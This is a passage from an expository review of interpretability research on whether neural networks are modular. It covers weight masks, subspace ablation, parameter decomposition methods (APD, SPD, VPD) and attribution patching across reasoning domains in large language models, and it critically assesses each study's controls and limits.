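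Csordás and colleagues also measure how much two masks overlap. Intersection over union divides the number of weights in both masks by the number in at least one. Intersection over minimum divides the same number by the size of the smaller mask. If addition used 100 weights and multiplication used the same 100 plus 280 others, the first measure would be 0.26 and the second would be 1. They trust accuracy more than overlap, because it isn't clear how much overlap a good solution should have.

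### Addition and multiplication

They looked for specialisation, which means using different weights for different functions, and reuse, which means using the same weights wherever the same function is needed. To test for specialisation, they used networks that added or multiplied two numbers below 100 and gave the last two digits of the answer. An extra input specified the operation, and both operations used the same input and output neurons. This encourages sharing, so any separation has to develop inside the network.

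Some separation developed in both feedforward networks, which pass information straight from input to output, and LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network. The two masks overlapped most in the first and last layers and less in between. With only the addition weights left, the feedforward network scored 100% on addition and 0% on multiplication, where it usually added instead.

The inverse masks give less clear results. Removing the addition weights from the feedforward network left 13% accuracy on addition and 69% on multiplication, which is fairly selective. Removing the multiplication weights left 17% on multiplication but only 20% on addition. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights, so removing them takes out much more of the network, including input and output connections that addition needs. In the LSTM, removing either operation's weights also made the network fail at the other. Csordás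 and colleagues conclude that there is some bias towards specialisation, which fits these mixed results.

### The same sum learned twice

To test for reuse, they trained networks to compute a + b and c + d, again keeping the last two digits. Each pair had its own input and output neurons. The feedforward network received one pair at a time, with the other set to zero, so it could have used the same adder for both. One LSTM received both pairs together and could add them at the same time or one after the other, while another had to process them in turn. The table shows average accuracy in per cent over ten runs. Guessing would give 1%.

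| Network | Pair tested | Whole network | Only pair 1 weights | Pair 1 weights removed | Only pair 2 weights | Pair 2 weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Pair 1 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 1 | 92 |
| Feedforward | Pair 2 | 100 | 1 | 94 | 100 | 21 |
| LSTM, pairs together | Pair 1 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 1 | 99 |
| LSTM, pairs together | Pair 2 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 2 |
| LSTM, pairs in turn | Pair 1 | 100 | 100 | 4 | 1 | 99 |
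| LSTM, pairs in turn | Pair 2 | 100 | 1 | 96 | 100 | 3 |

Removing the pair 1 weights from the feedforward network leaves 20% accuracy on pair 1 and 94% on pair 2. The network has learned the same operation twice, in largely separate sets of weights.

Part of this separation is built in, because removing the pair 1 weights also cuts the connections to the inputs and outputs that only pair 1 uses. Csordás and colleagues therefore repeated the test, but kept all the necessary input and output connections and removed the pair 1 weights only from the layers between. Accuracy in the feedforward network was then 7% on pair 1 and 62% on pair 2. In the LSTM that received both pairs together, it was 16% and 97%. The copies are therefore separate inside the network too, though less cleanly in the feedforward network.

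They also checked that the masks could detect sharing. After training, they copied one pair's input and output weights over the other's, so that the middle layers could not distinguish the pairs. The two masks then overlapped almost completely in those layers. One set of middle weights can therefore serve both pairs, although training didn't produce that solution.

When the first and last layers were left unmasked and one pair's weights were removed only from the middle layers, the network scored about 90% on both that pair and the other. The network apparently contains several subnetworks that can do the same sum. A mask therefore finds one set of weights that is sufficient for a function, but there may be others.

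Networks also reused few weights when they learned tasks one after another. Csordás and colleagues trained a network on a series of MNIST tasks, each with the pixels scrambled in a different fixed order. They gave the network a new first layer for each task and froze the later weights that earlier tasks used. The new layer could unscramble the pixels, so ideally each new task would reuse all of the frozen weights, but it reused less than 20% of them while there were still free weights. Sharing rose only when the layers filled up, starting with the small last layer, or when the masks that select each task's weights started out strongly favouring old ones. The set-up may itself discourage reuse, since the free weights can adapt to the new task and the frozen ones can't.

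### Rules and special cases

A network that reuses its parts should be able to apply a familiar rule in a new combination. The SCAN dataset tests this with simple commands that a network must translate into actions, such as "jump twice" into "JUMP JUMP". In one version, the training examples include "jump" only on its own, while other verbs appear in combinations such as "walk twice". Ordinary networks trained on these examples do badly on "jump twice".

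The networks might have learned the rule for "twice" without learning that "jump" is a verb like the others. To rule this out, Csordás and colleagues first trained an LSTM and a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) on all kinds of commands. They then trained masks on only the restricted examples. If the networks used one "twice" rule for every verb, the mask would have to keep it for "walk twice", and "jump twice" should still work. But accuracy on the missing combinations fell sharply, and the mask had removed nearly half of the LSTM's output weights for JUMP. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned patterns for particular combinations rather than a general rule.

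This conclusion may be too strong. The restricted examples never require "jump" to interact with "twice", so the penalty favors masks that cut any weight connecting them, even if the rule itself is intact. The masked networks also did better than networks trained only on the restricted examples, so something general survived the masking. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) point out that Csordás and colleagues never looked for a subnetwork that performs the "repeat" operation itself.

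The Mathematics Dataset, which contains school-level problems, gave a similar result. Transformers trained on easy, medium and hard problems lost accuracy on the hard ones when masked using the easy ones, in all five tasks, which included sorting numbers and differentiating polynomials. The size of the drop is difficult to interpret because the hard sets contain some easy problems.

In the last experiment, Csordás and colleagues trained masks on nine of the ten classes of CIFAR-10 photographs and kept the output connections of the missing class. Accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60% in a small convolutional network and by nearly 100% in the much deeper ResNet-110. Accuracy on the other classes barely fell. Without the weights specific to airplanes, the network labeled airplanes as birds or ships, probably because photographs of all three often have a blue background.

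This is compatible with Hod and colleagues' finding that clusters weren't specific to classes, because neurons can serve many classes even when some of their connections serve only one. Unlike clustering, masks are trained to find class-specific weights. The masks may also exaggerate the separation. When the training data includes no airplanes, a mask can lower the loss by actively suppressing the answer "airplane", so a large drop in performance on airplanes doesn't prove that all the removed weights detect them.

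### Why sharing follows the wiring

Addition and multiplication shared weights where they had inputs and outputs in common, despite being different operations. The two additions had separate inputs and outputs and shared very few weights. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where information enters and leaves the network than on the operation performed.

They suggest that moving the data is the difficult part. To use one adder for both pairs, the network must bring each pair to the same neurons in the same form and then send each answer to the right output. Ordinary networks have no separate mechanism for this, and the weights that move data also transform it. Transformers can apply the same weights at several positions, so they could use one multiplier for both products in a × b + c × d. In a × b × c, however, the second multiplication needs the result of the first,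 so it has to happen in a later layer, which has its own weights.

The training loss also doesn't reward a network for avoiding duplicates, since a network with spare capacity can give the same answers with two adders as with one. Training therefore seems to separate functions when their inputs and outputs are separate, even if the functions are identical. The clusters that responded to only one half of the digit images fit this pattern. This separation helps interpretability only partly, because an analyst gets more parts than there are functions and can't assume that one adder works the same way as another.

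Location does not fully explain specialisation, though. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained networks to compute five results, including a + b, ab and a(a + b), from the same inputs but at separate outputs. If sharing follows the wiring, all five computations should share the early layers, and the later layers should specialise. This happened clearly only with an L1 penalty on the weights. In the deepest middle layer, a score for how much each weight's influence concentrates on one result reached 0.88 with a strong penalty and 0.28 without one. Separate outputs seem to allow specialisation without being enough to produce it.

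If location matters, language models should reuse more, since every task enters and leaves them as text through the same weights. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) finds that two different tasks in GPT-2 Medium share about 78% of the attention heads they rely on (the components that move information between positions in the text). Reuse is much more limited when the same arithmetic appears in digits and in words. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) compares the most important 1% of units for each format in 13 models. The sets for digits and English have an average intersection over union of 0.145, meaning they share about a quarter of their units. Two random sets of that size would score about 0.005. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) similarly finds that symbols,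 computer code and word problems share a small core of the most important arithmetic neurons, while less important neurons are more specific to one format.

### What a mask can create

Training a mask might create a function that the network never had. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) froze networks at their random starting weights and trained only a mask. These networks classified MNIST digits with up to 95.3% accuracy and CIFAR-10 photographs with up to 65.4%, where guessing gives about 10%. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) reports matching the performance of a dense network with a mask alone. A mask that adds correctly is therefore weak evidence that the original network contained an adder.

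Csordás and colleagues argue that the risk of a mask creating a new computation is lower in their experiments because the network can already do each subtask, so keeping the weights that do it is the easiest way to get a good mask. They checked this by masking only the early layers or only the late ones. If the mask had created a new computation, the masked layers should no longer work with the unmasked ones. In most cases accuracy fell only slightly. The exception was a large feedforward network on double addition, though a smaller version of it passed the check. They also trained two masks for the same pair of CIFAR-10 classes and found an average intersection over union of 93%. This overlap makes it unlikely that the masks are chance results of random sampling, though training could still produce the same new function each time.

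Another check is to run the method on a network whose parts are already known. The method in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) learns masks over the connections between a transformer's components. It perfectly recovers the circuits in two transformers that researchers had compiled from written programs. This is encouraging, but compiled networks are probably much tidier than trained ones.

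As the most direct control, Lepori and colleagues ran the same search on untrained networks. Their networks were given four images and had to pick the one that broke a rule, such as "one shape is inside the other and touches it". They trained masks for each half of the rule, to look for modules within a single task. Even in random networks, they could find a subnetwork that detected one property and ignored the other. But removing it did not selectively impair the network's ability to detect that property. ResNet-50 fell to chance on everything, and BERT-Small, a small language model given a similar task with sentences, often lost the ability to detect the other property instead.

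In the trained networks, removing a subnetwork usually did more damage to its own property than to the other, which is much better evidence of a module than a working mask. The results varied by property. In ResNet-50 networks trained on a rule about touching and the number of shapes, touching had a compact module while number was more spread out. Three of the six ResNet-50 results did not differ significantly from those for random networks, whereas all the BERT-Small results did. The comparison somewhat favours the trained networks, because Lepori and colleagues chose the mask settings that produced the most selective damage in each trained network, then used the same settings on the random ones without searching for their best settings.

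## Modules that cut across neurons

Many neurons in trained networks take part in several unrelated functions. If every neuron does, removing any group of them will damage several functions at once. Saha and colleagues argue that such a network can still have modules, because a claim about its neurons is not a claim about its computation. In the fully mixed copying network, both middle neurons serve both outputs, but each output depends on its own direction in their activity. A module can therefore be a subspace, meaning a set of directions in a layer's activity, rather than a list of neurons.

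### Rotated and slanted axes

Saha and colleagues define three nested levels of modularity. At the strictest level, two functions occupy separate groups of neurons. At the middle level, they can occupy any two subspaces at right angles, which a rotation can line up with the axes. At the loosest level, they can occupy any two subspaces that an invertible linear map can separate, even if the subspaces are not at right angles, as long as the map does not stretch some directions too much more than others.

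The fully mixed copying network meets the middle standard because its two directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are at right angles. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each signal its own coordinate.

Rotation isn't enough when the signals' directions aren't perpendicular. Suppose two neurons carry the signals a and b as h₁ = a + b and h₂ = b, so that later layers recover a as h₁ − h₂. If a = 10 and b = 5, the neurons hold (15, 5), and setting h₂ to zero removes b but changes the recovered a to 15. No rotation lets us remove each signal without changing the other. The coordinates h₁ − h₂ and h₂ do, because they equal a and b. Setting the second coordinate to zero and mapping back leaves (10, 0) in the neurons, so later layers recover a = 10 and b = 0.

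Saha and colleagues look for such coordinates in a recurrent network by choosing two tasks, A and B, and training a map that splits the network's activity into three blocks. A linear readout must be able to produce the answers to task A from one block and the answers to task B from another. The third block holds everything else. They then run the network on new trials. At every time step, they set one block to zero, map the activity back and let the network continue.

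They score the result with a double dissociation index:

DDI = max(0, min(s_A, s_B) − max(c_A, c_B))

Here s_A is the accuracy lost on task A when task A's own block is removed, and c_A is the accuracy lost on task A when task B's block is removed. s_B and c_B are the same quantities for task B. The index compares the smaller intended effect (s) with the larger side effect (c).

### Recurrent networks with mixed neurons

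The networks trained on eleven cognitive tasks follow a design from *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks* (Yang, Joglekar and colleagues, 2019). For each neuron and pair of tasks, Yang and colleagues measured how much the neuron's activity varies in each task, then divided the difference by the sum. A neuron that varies in only one of the tasks scores 1 or −1. When Saha and colleagues repeated this for two unrelated tasks, 74% of the neurons in softplus networks scored above 0.5 or below −0.5, compared with 30% in tanh networks. Yang and colleagues had concluded that tanh networks lack modular structure. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, suggested that the structure exists but doesn't line up with single neurons.

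The ablations support Driscoll and colleagues. For the two unrelated tasks, the tanh networks had an index of 0.00 on single neurons. Saha and colleagues searched for a better grouping of neurons, but this raised the index only to 0.08, compared with 0.37 for a rotation and 0.47 for a linear map. The softplus networks already scored 0.59 on single neurons, and a rotation gave 0.73 and a linear map 0.70. An answer counts as correct if it points within 36 degrees of the target, so random answers score 20%, and an ablation that reduces a network to guessing can give an index of at most about 0.8. The softplus networks' best score is close to that limit, while the tanh networks' best is a little over half of it.

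The search somewhat favours the looser levels, because the rotation starts from the ranking of neurons, the linear map starts from the learned rotation, and each search keeps the best version it finds. We should therefore expect some improvement from level to level, but this is unlikely to explain a rise from 0.08 to 0.37.

Saha and colleagues also trained ten tanh networks on a task in which noisy evidence about motion and colour arrives together and a context signal specifies which to report. Groups of neurons and rotations both gave an index close to zero. Only the linear map separated the two functions:

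| Part removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 87% |
| Motion subspace | 51% | 84% |
| Colour subspace | 85% | 56% |
| Everything else | 72% | 72% |

These averages give an index of about 0.28. Guessing scores 50%, so the most we could expect is about 0.37. The last row shows that both functions also depend on activity outside their own subspaces, so the network isn't simply two modules side by side.

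A direction in a network's activity can carry information without the network depending on that direction. In the same networks, a standard method picks out the single direction that best predicts the motion evidence, and this direction accounts for 77% of the variation in that evidence. Removing that direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the network either doesn't use the information there or has it elsewhere as well.

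### Retrieval instead of ablation in larger models

Saha and colleagues write in their abstract that content and style, and syntax and semantics, dissociate "under subspace ablation" in the vision and language models. But their experiments on these models only test whether similar items lie close together in the subspaces, without removing anything.

For vision models, they trained the map on photographs redrawn in the styles of different paintings. The training placed versions of the same scene close together in one subspace (content) and images in the same style close together in the other (style). They then found the 99 nearest neighbours, in each subspace, of 10,000 new images covering every combination of 100 scenes and 100 styles. In Swin-Base, a vision transformer, same-style neighbours were 16 times as common in the style subspace as in the content subspace, and same-content neighbours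 were five times as common in the content subspace as in the style subspace. With a rotation, the ratios were 7.2 and 2.6, and with groups of neurons both were close to 1, which means no separation. In ResNets, an older family of convolutional networks, both ratios stayed below 1.3 even with a linear map.

The language test used paraphrases, which share a meaning, and sentences that share a grammatical template but use different words. Its score is 0 if both subspaces retrieve the right sentences equally often and 1 if only the intended subspace retrieves any of them. In GPT-2 XL, when only the nearest neighbour was counted, groups of neurons scored 0 on both syntax and meaning. A rotation scored 0.85 on syntax and 0.48 on meaning, and a linear map scored 0.95 and 0.79.

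These results show that the models represent the two kinds of information in separable directions, but not that the models can lose one function and keep the other. Saha and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and propose testing whether removing the content subspace impairs object recognition but not texture judgements.

### Could the search separate anything?

A supervised search over all linear maps has so much freedom that it might find two subspaces for any two functions a researcher names. Saha and colleagues checked for this in several ways. On the motion and colour task, they replaced each learned map with 100 random maps that stretched the activity by the same amounts but in random directions, and the average index fell from 0.26 to 0.0009. When they retrained the maps on shuffled answers, it was 0.01. Shuffling the content and style labels of the images also reduced the retrieval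 scores to chance.

These controls rule out separations made from nothing, but they are fairly easy to pass because shuffled answers have no relation to the network's activity, which leaves little for any readout to find. A harder test is whether the search separates two real functions that share their computation. In one of the eleven tasks, the network must identify which of two stimuli is stronger. Another task adds a delay between the stimuli, and a third adds a distracting stimulus that the network must ignore. The first task should share its comparison with each of the other two. Even with the most favourable settings, the index for these pairs was at most 0.052 in softplus networks and 0.002 in tanh networks.

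A similar test on images applied the search to two functions: representing the exact content of a picture of a digit and representing the digit's identity. These should be impossible to separate, since the exact content determines which digit it is, and the search failed to separate them. Together with the paired tasks, this is good evidence that the method doesn't separate functions in every case.

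Some of the separation in the vision models may not come from training, because style consists largely of colour and texture, which even an untrained network might keep in separable directions. Running the search on untrained models with the true labels, much as Lepori and colleagues did with masks, would show how much of the separation comes from training.

### Splitting the parameters

The subspace search requires a researcher to name two functions in advance, and it divides activity, not the weights that produce it. Parameter decomposition has neither restriction. It tries to write a network's parameters as a sum of components such that the network uses only a few of them to process each input.

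The components need not correspond to individual weights. Suppose a layer doubles each of its two inputs, so that h₁ = 2x₁ and h₂ = 2x₂. Its weights seem to form two separate paths, but they are also the sum of two other pieces. One piece adds x₁ + x₂ to both neurons, and the other adds x₁ − x₂ to the first neuron and subtracts it from the second. If the two inputs are always either equal or opposite, every input needs only one of these pieces. The input (3, 3) gives (6, 6) through the first piece and nothing through the second, while (3, −3) gives nothing through the first and (6, −6) through the second. If instead one input is always zero, the original paths are the better division, so the best decomposition depends on the data as well as the weights.

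Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the approach in January 2025 as Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). Each component has as many parameters as the whole network. For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate which components matter most, runs the network with only the top few, and trains the components to reproduce the original output. A further penalty keeps the components simple. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, list three drawbacks of APD: it needs a lot of memory, it works only if the researcher guesses well how many components each input needs, and it relies on gradients, which are often a poor guide to which components matter. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) developed a related method, local loss landscape decomposition, which looks for directions in parameter space that account for the gradients of the loss instead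 of testing which components can be removed.

Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) followed in June 2025 and uses much smaller pieces. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ. Each subcomponent measures the incoming activity along one direction, v_c, and writes the result along one direction, u_c. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition.

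SPD also replaces gradients with a learned prediction of each subcomponent's causal importance on each input, a number g between 0 and 1. It then multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between g and 1, so a subcomponent with an importance of 1 is unchanged, while one with an importance of 0 can be scaled by anything from 0 to 1. Training keeps the output close to the original and penalises high importances, so a subcomponent should keep a high importance only on inputs where the network needs it. In small networks whose mechanisms were known in advance, SPD recovered them, including in two where APD struggled.

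### Why any combination must be removable

Removing all the subcomponents judged unimportant at once, and checking that the output stays the same, would be a simpler test, but it can miss subcomponents that cancel each other out. For example, two subcomponents could add 5 and −5 to the same output. Removing both changes nothing, while removing either one alone changes the output by 5, so both take part in the computation.

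The simpler test would also accept a decomposition unrelated to how the network works. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes one that has a separate component for every training example, built to give the right output for that example alone. Each input then needs exactly one component, and the reconstruction is perfect, but the result is only a lookup table. Partly switching on the components for other examples ruins the output, so a test that does this would reject the decomposition.

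But random strengths rarely produce the worst combination. The 2026 paper introduces adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which also uses gradient ascent to find the strengths that damage the output most. VPD adds a penalty on subcomponents that are important very often, to break up any that do two unrelated jobs.

An adversary with complete freedom would make the test too strict. Suppose 100 inactive circuits each add noise of 0.01 to an output, half of them positive and half negative, so that the noise cancels. An adversary that removes the negative half shifts the output by 0.5, even though the network never relied on any of these circuits. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same strengths for a whole batch of texts when they evaluate a decomposition. It can then exploit systematic flaws but not noise peculiar to one text.

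### A language model in 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on ordinary text. They decomposed 24 weight matrices, leaving out those that convert words into activity and back. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents ended up in use. On average, the model needs 205 of those in use, or 2.1%, at each position in a text.

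The table shows how well the model predicts text when different subcomponents remain. The last column gives the share of its original training that the model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones, others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
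| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The 205 subcomponents therefore produce a working language model, but a clearly worse one. Each of the others matters little on its own, but removing them all degrades the model as much as undoing most of its training.

The adversarial test is more worrying. It measures how far the model's predictions move from the original (0 means no change) when an adversary chooses strengths for the supposedly unimportant subcomponents. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320, by which point the predictions bore no relation to the original. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't desirable, but they think a decomposition should be much more robust than this one. They don't know how much robustness would be enough.

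VPD does seem to avoid producing spurious pieces. Given between half and four times the usual number of subcomponents, it used 6,500 to 7,000 every time (by a slightly different count). Transcoders, which imitate a layer with a wider and more sparsely active one, used nearly all the extra capacity. VPD also needed fewer active pieces than transcoders to predict equally well, but this clear advantage disappeared when both methods trained on the same objective.

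One prediction shows how using an adversary changes the result of a search for subcomponents. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues first searched without an adversary for the smallest set of subcomponents that preserves this prediction, and found six. Some carry the information that the princess is female to the next word, and the others respond to the verb and favour a pronoun. With only these six, the probability rises to 0.895, but it falls below 0.0005 when an adversary sets the strengths of the other subcomponents. This is evidence against treating the six as the model's pronoun module. A search that included an adversary kept 150 subcomponents, and the adversary could then lower the probability only to 0.443.

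The six are enough to produce the word, but the model has many other processes that favour other words, and something must suppress them. Bushnaq and colleagues think most methods that use masks to find subnetworks have this problem, and they name Csordás and colleagues' work among those that learn masks without such a test. A small mask that performs a function may reveal little about how many parts the intact network uses for it.

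### Attention shared among heads

VPD's subcomponents can span several attention heads in a transformer, although researchers often treat each head as a unit. In the second layer of the model, most of the subcomponents that control where the six heads attend have some weight in every head, and none belongs to just one.

One pair of subcomponents makes the heads attend to recent words. A head's attention depends on a query from the current position and a key from each earlier one. In this pair, the query subcomponent is important at 97% of positions and the key subcomponent at almost all of them, and the two match most strongly at short distances. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent words in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference. An analyst who studied the heads one at a time might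 instead call one of them the previous-word module, because it places about 60% of its attention on the previous word.

Another query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It matters mainly when "it" or "there" came earlier, as in "there is". It is concentrated in two heads and works through two key subcomponents, one for "it" and one that responds most strongly to "there". The two keys overlap, since both detect phrases such as "it is". Behaviours can therefore span several heads and share heads with one another.

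Bushnaq and colleagues also edited by hand a subcomponent that is active at the start of emoticons, such as the colon in a smiley. They redirected its output towards the letter "o", and the model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. This is a useful test of a module because changing a well-separated part should have few side effects. But a conventional method that trained a small correction on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects, and Bushnaq and colleagues say they picked a favourable case. The edit shows that one subcomponent can control a specific behaviour, though that subcomponent may not be unusually well isolated.

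### From subcomponents to components

A mechanism may need several subcomponents in different matrices, so Bushnaq and colleagues also group them. They choose groups that make it cheap to describe which parts the model uses:

cost = Σᵢ sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ)

Here k is the number of groups, sᵢ is the number of positions at which group i is important, and rᵢ is the number of subcomponents in it. Each time a group is active, the description must include its name, which takes log₂ k bits, and its contents, which take more bits for a larger group. α sets the balance between the two. Merging two groups saves bits on names if they are usually active together, but wastes bits on contents if one is often active without the other. With 10,000 groups and α = 10, two equally common subcomponents should merge if each is active at least 60% of the time that the other is.

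The algorithm starts with each subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merges pairs of groups, usually choosing one of the best-scoring merges. It uses only activity at the same position in the text, so it can miss a mechanism whose parts act on different words. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully, and they rarely used the groups in their analysis because most subcomponents made sense on their own.

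### Few active parts can still interact strongly

Bushnaq and colleagues connect modularity with sparse use, the idea that a network has distinct parts that do different things on different inputs. But sparse use does not guarantee weak coupling. Suppose a ReLU neuron has a bias of −1.5, and two components each add 1 to its input. With either one alone, the neuron outputs 0, but with both it outputs 0.5. Even if only these two components out of ten thousand are active, an analyst who studies them separately will miss their combined effect.

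Parts can also be independent without being sparse. The copying network with separate paths uses both paths on nearly every input, although neither path affects the other. Grouping by joint activity would merge them into one component. A decomposition that minimises the number of active parts can miss a division that an analyst would find useful, and the parts it finds may still be tightly coupled.

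Bushnaq and colleagues made a preliminary attempt to measure the coupling directly. They looked at subcomponents that feed the neurons in each layer, where the nonlinear function lets one subcomponent change the effect of another. Their score for a pair multiplies how much the two subcomponents' weights reach the same neurons by how much both are strongly active and important at the same positions. They scale the score so that each subcomponent scores 1 with itself.

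In the first layer, most pairs scored far below 1. Many of the high scores were between members of the same group, as we would expect of modules, and many others came from a few subcomponents that interacted with nearly everything. The second layer had considerably more interactions than the other layers and the fewest subcomponents in use, 848 compared with 1,943 to 3,709. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the decomposition went partly wrong there.

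The low scores are weaker evidence of independence than they look. The score includes joint activity, so two subcomponents that are rarely active together will score close to zero even if they would affect each other strongly when both were active. Only about 2% of the subcomponents are important at any position, so sparse use alone would make most scores low. Shuffling each subcomponent's weights among the neurons while keeping its activity the same would show whether the weights add to the separation, but the investigation has no such control. Bushnaq and colleagues call the measure crude because it doesn't track whether an interaction changes the model's output. They argue that training should discourage unrelated circuits in the same layer from interfering with each other, because the interference would produce errors. Their measurements are compatible with this argument but don't yet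 test it.

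## Evidence from large language models

Decomposing a network's parameters is still difficult in a model with 67 million parameters, and most of the models in this section are far larger. Researchers therefore estimate how much each neuron contributes to a task, which takes less computation, and then check whether different tasks depend on different neurons. The largest such comparison, by Han and colleagues, is also the strongest evidence so far that large language models are modular.

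### Attribution patching

The method needs pairs of prompts that are almost identical but have different correct answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". One could test a neuron directly by running the model on the first prompt, replacing that neuron's activation with its value from the second, and measuring how much the model's preference for "are" falls. But the models have 1.3 to 2.5 million neurons in their feed-forward layers (the layers that process each position in the text separately), so testing them all this way would take more than a million runs for each pair.

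Attribution patching estimates the result for all neurons at once:

attributionᵢ = (zᵢ − z′ᵢ) × ∂m/∂zᵢ

Here zᵢ and z′ᵢ are the activations of neuron i on the original and alternative prompts, and m is the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is". The gradient, ∂m/∂zᵢ, is the rate at which m changes with the neuron's activation. One run on each prompt gives the activations, and one backward pass gives all the gradients.

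Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to m, the preference for "are". Its attribution is (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1, so replacing the 3 with the 1 should lower m by about 1. A neuron that detects the plural but has no influence on the verb scores 0, because its gradient is zero. A neuron that is essential to both sentences but has the same activation in each also scores 0. The method therefore finds neurons that affect the verb differently in the two prompts, and it can miss others that the task requires.

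The estimate also assumes that effects are proportional to changes in activation. If either of two neurons is enough to produce "are", a small change to one of them has no effect, so both can score close to zero and attribution patching can miss them.

### Forty-six tasks in six models

Han and colleagues used 46 tasks. Eight test language, such as verb agreement, and 20 test formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code). Nine test physical reasoning, such as knowing that a rubber duck floats and an iron chain sinks, and nine test social reasoning, such as knowing that someone who wins feels joyful and someone who loses feels sad. The four domains correspond to four networks in the human brain, although neuroscientists have not tested many of these tasks on people.

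The six models have 24 to 123 billion parameters. A model gets a pair right only if it prefers the correct answer on both prompts, so guessing would score 25%. For each model, Han and colleagues kept only the tasks on which it scored at least 60%. They took the 0.1% of neurons with the highest attribution for each task and measured the overlap between every two tasks' sets of neurons as intersection over union.

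The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If each task has 1,000 top neurons, two tasks share about 229 of them when they are in the same domain and about 58 when they are not. Even tasks in the same domain therefore have mostly different top neurons. Clustering the tasks by overlap still nearly recovers the four domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance).

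To test whether these neurons matter, Han and colleagues took the top neurons for one task and ran the model on another task. They replaced the neurons' activations with their values on the second task's alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't.

| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
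|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

All six models show the overall pattern, but the averages are weighted toward formal reasoning, whose 20 tasks supply 380 of the 580 same-domain combinations in the ablation test. If each domain counts equally, the average same-domain loss falls from 25.9 points to 19.1. For social reasoning, the loss within the domain isn't statistically significantly different from the loss elsewhere (p = 0.07).

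### Low overlap is not weak coupling

Han and colleagues conclude that the models have a modular architecture like the brain's. However, the separation is much sharper among the top 0.1% of neurons than further down the ranking. For the top 5%, the overlap is 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them, a ratio of 1.4, compared with 4.3 for the top 0.1%. Larger sets overlap more by chance, as Han and colleagues point out, but two random sets of this size would overlap by only 2.6%. In one model, Qwen2.5-32B, ablating the top 5% lowered performance by 43 points within domains and 17 points across them. So the domains differ most in their most important neurons and share many of the less important ones.

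Groups that share no neurons can still depend on each other, as in the digit networks of Béna and Goodman. Han and colleagues propose that language neurons, the only ones with a substantial presence in the early layers, parse the text before reasoning neurons in later layers work on it. If so, the reasoning neurons could depend strongly on the language neurons even though the overlap between the two groups is only 1%.

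The ablation test comes closer to measuring coupling, but it misses some because of how it replaces activations. For example, a neuron that tracks grammar probably has nearly the same activation on "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =", so swapping one value for the other changes almost nothing, even if the model needs that neuron to do the sum. The loss across domains is therefore small partly because of this replacement method.

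Han and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen2.5-32B by setting the neurons to zero and, separately, to their average activation. These methods do remove whatever a neuron contributes to both prompts, and the losses across domains were still at most 1.3 points. This answers the objection well, at least for the top neurons in one model.

But the losses within domains shrank too. For formal reasoning, the loss fell from 32.9 points to 8.0 when the neurons were set to their average activations and 6.2 when they were set to zero. For physical reasoning, it fell from 14.9 to 1.8 and 3.7, respectively. So the model keeps most of its performance without these neurons, and the large losses come from feeding it misleading information through them. Backup neurons, which attribution patching tends to miss, would explain this. The top neurons are selective, but they seem to be only a small part of whatever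 carries out each kind of reasoning.

### Wording, format and answers

Tasks in one domain share vocabulary as well as a kind of reasoning, so one objection is that the shared vocabulary alone produces the overlap. Han and colleagues have two replies.

Their first reply is the comparison with GPT-2, which lacks the finer division among kinds of reasoning. GPT-2 scored 77% on language but only 3% on formal, 5% on physical and 9% on social reasoning. Its reasoning scores are below the 25% expected from guessing because it usually gave the same answer to both prompts in a pair. This makes GPT-2 a poor control, because attribution patching has little to trace when a model hardly reacts to the difference between two prompts. The missing division may therefore not be evidence about vocabulary.

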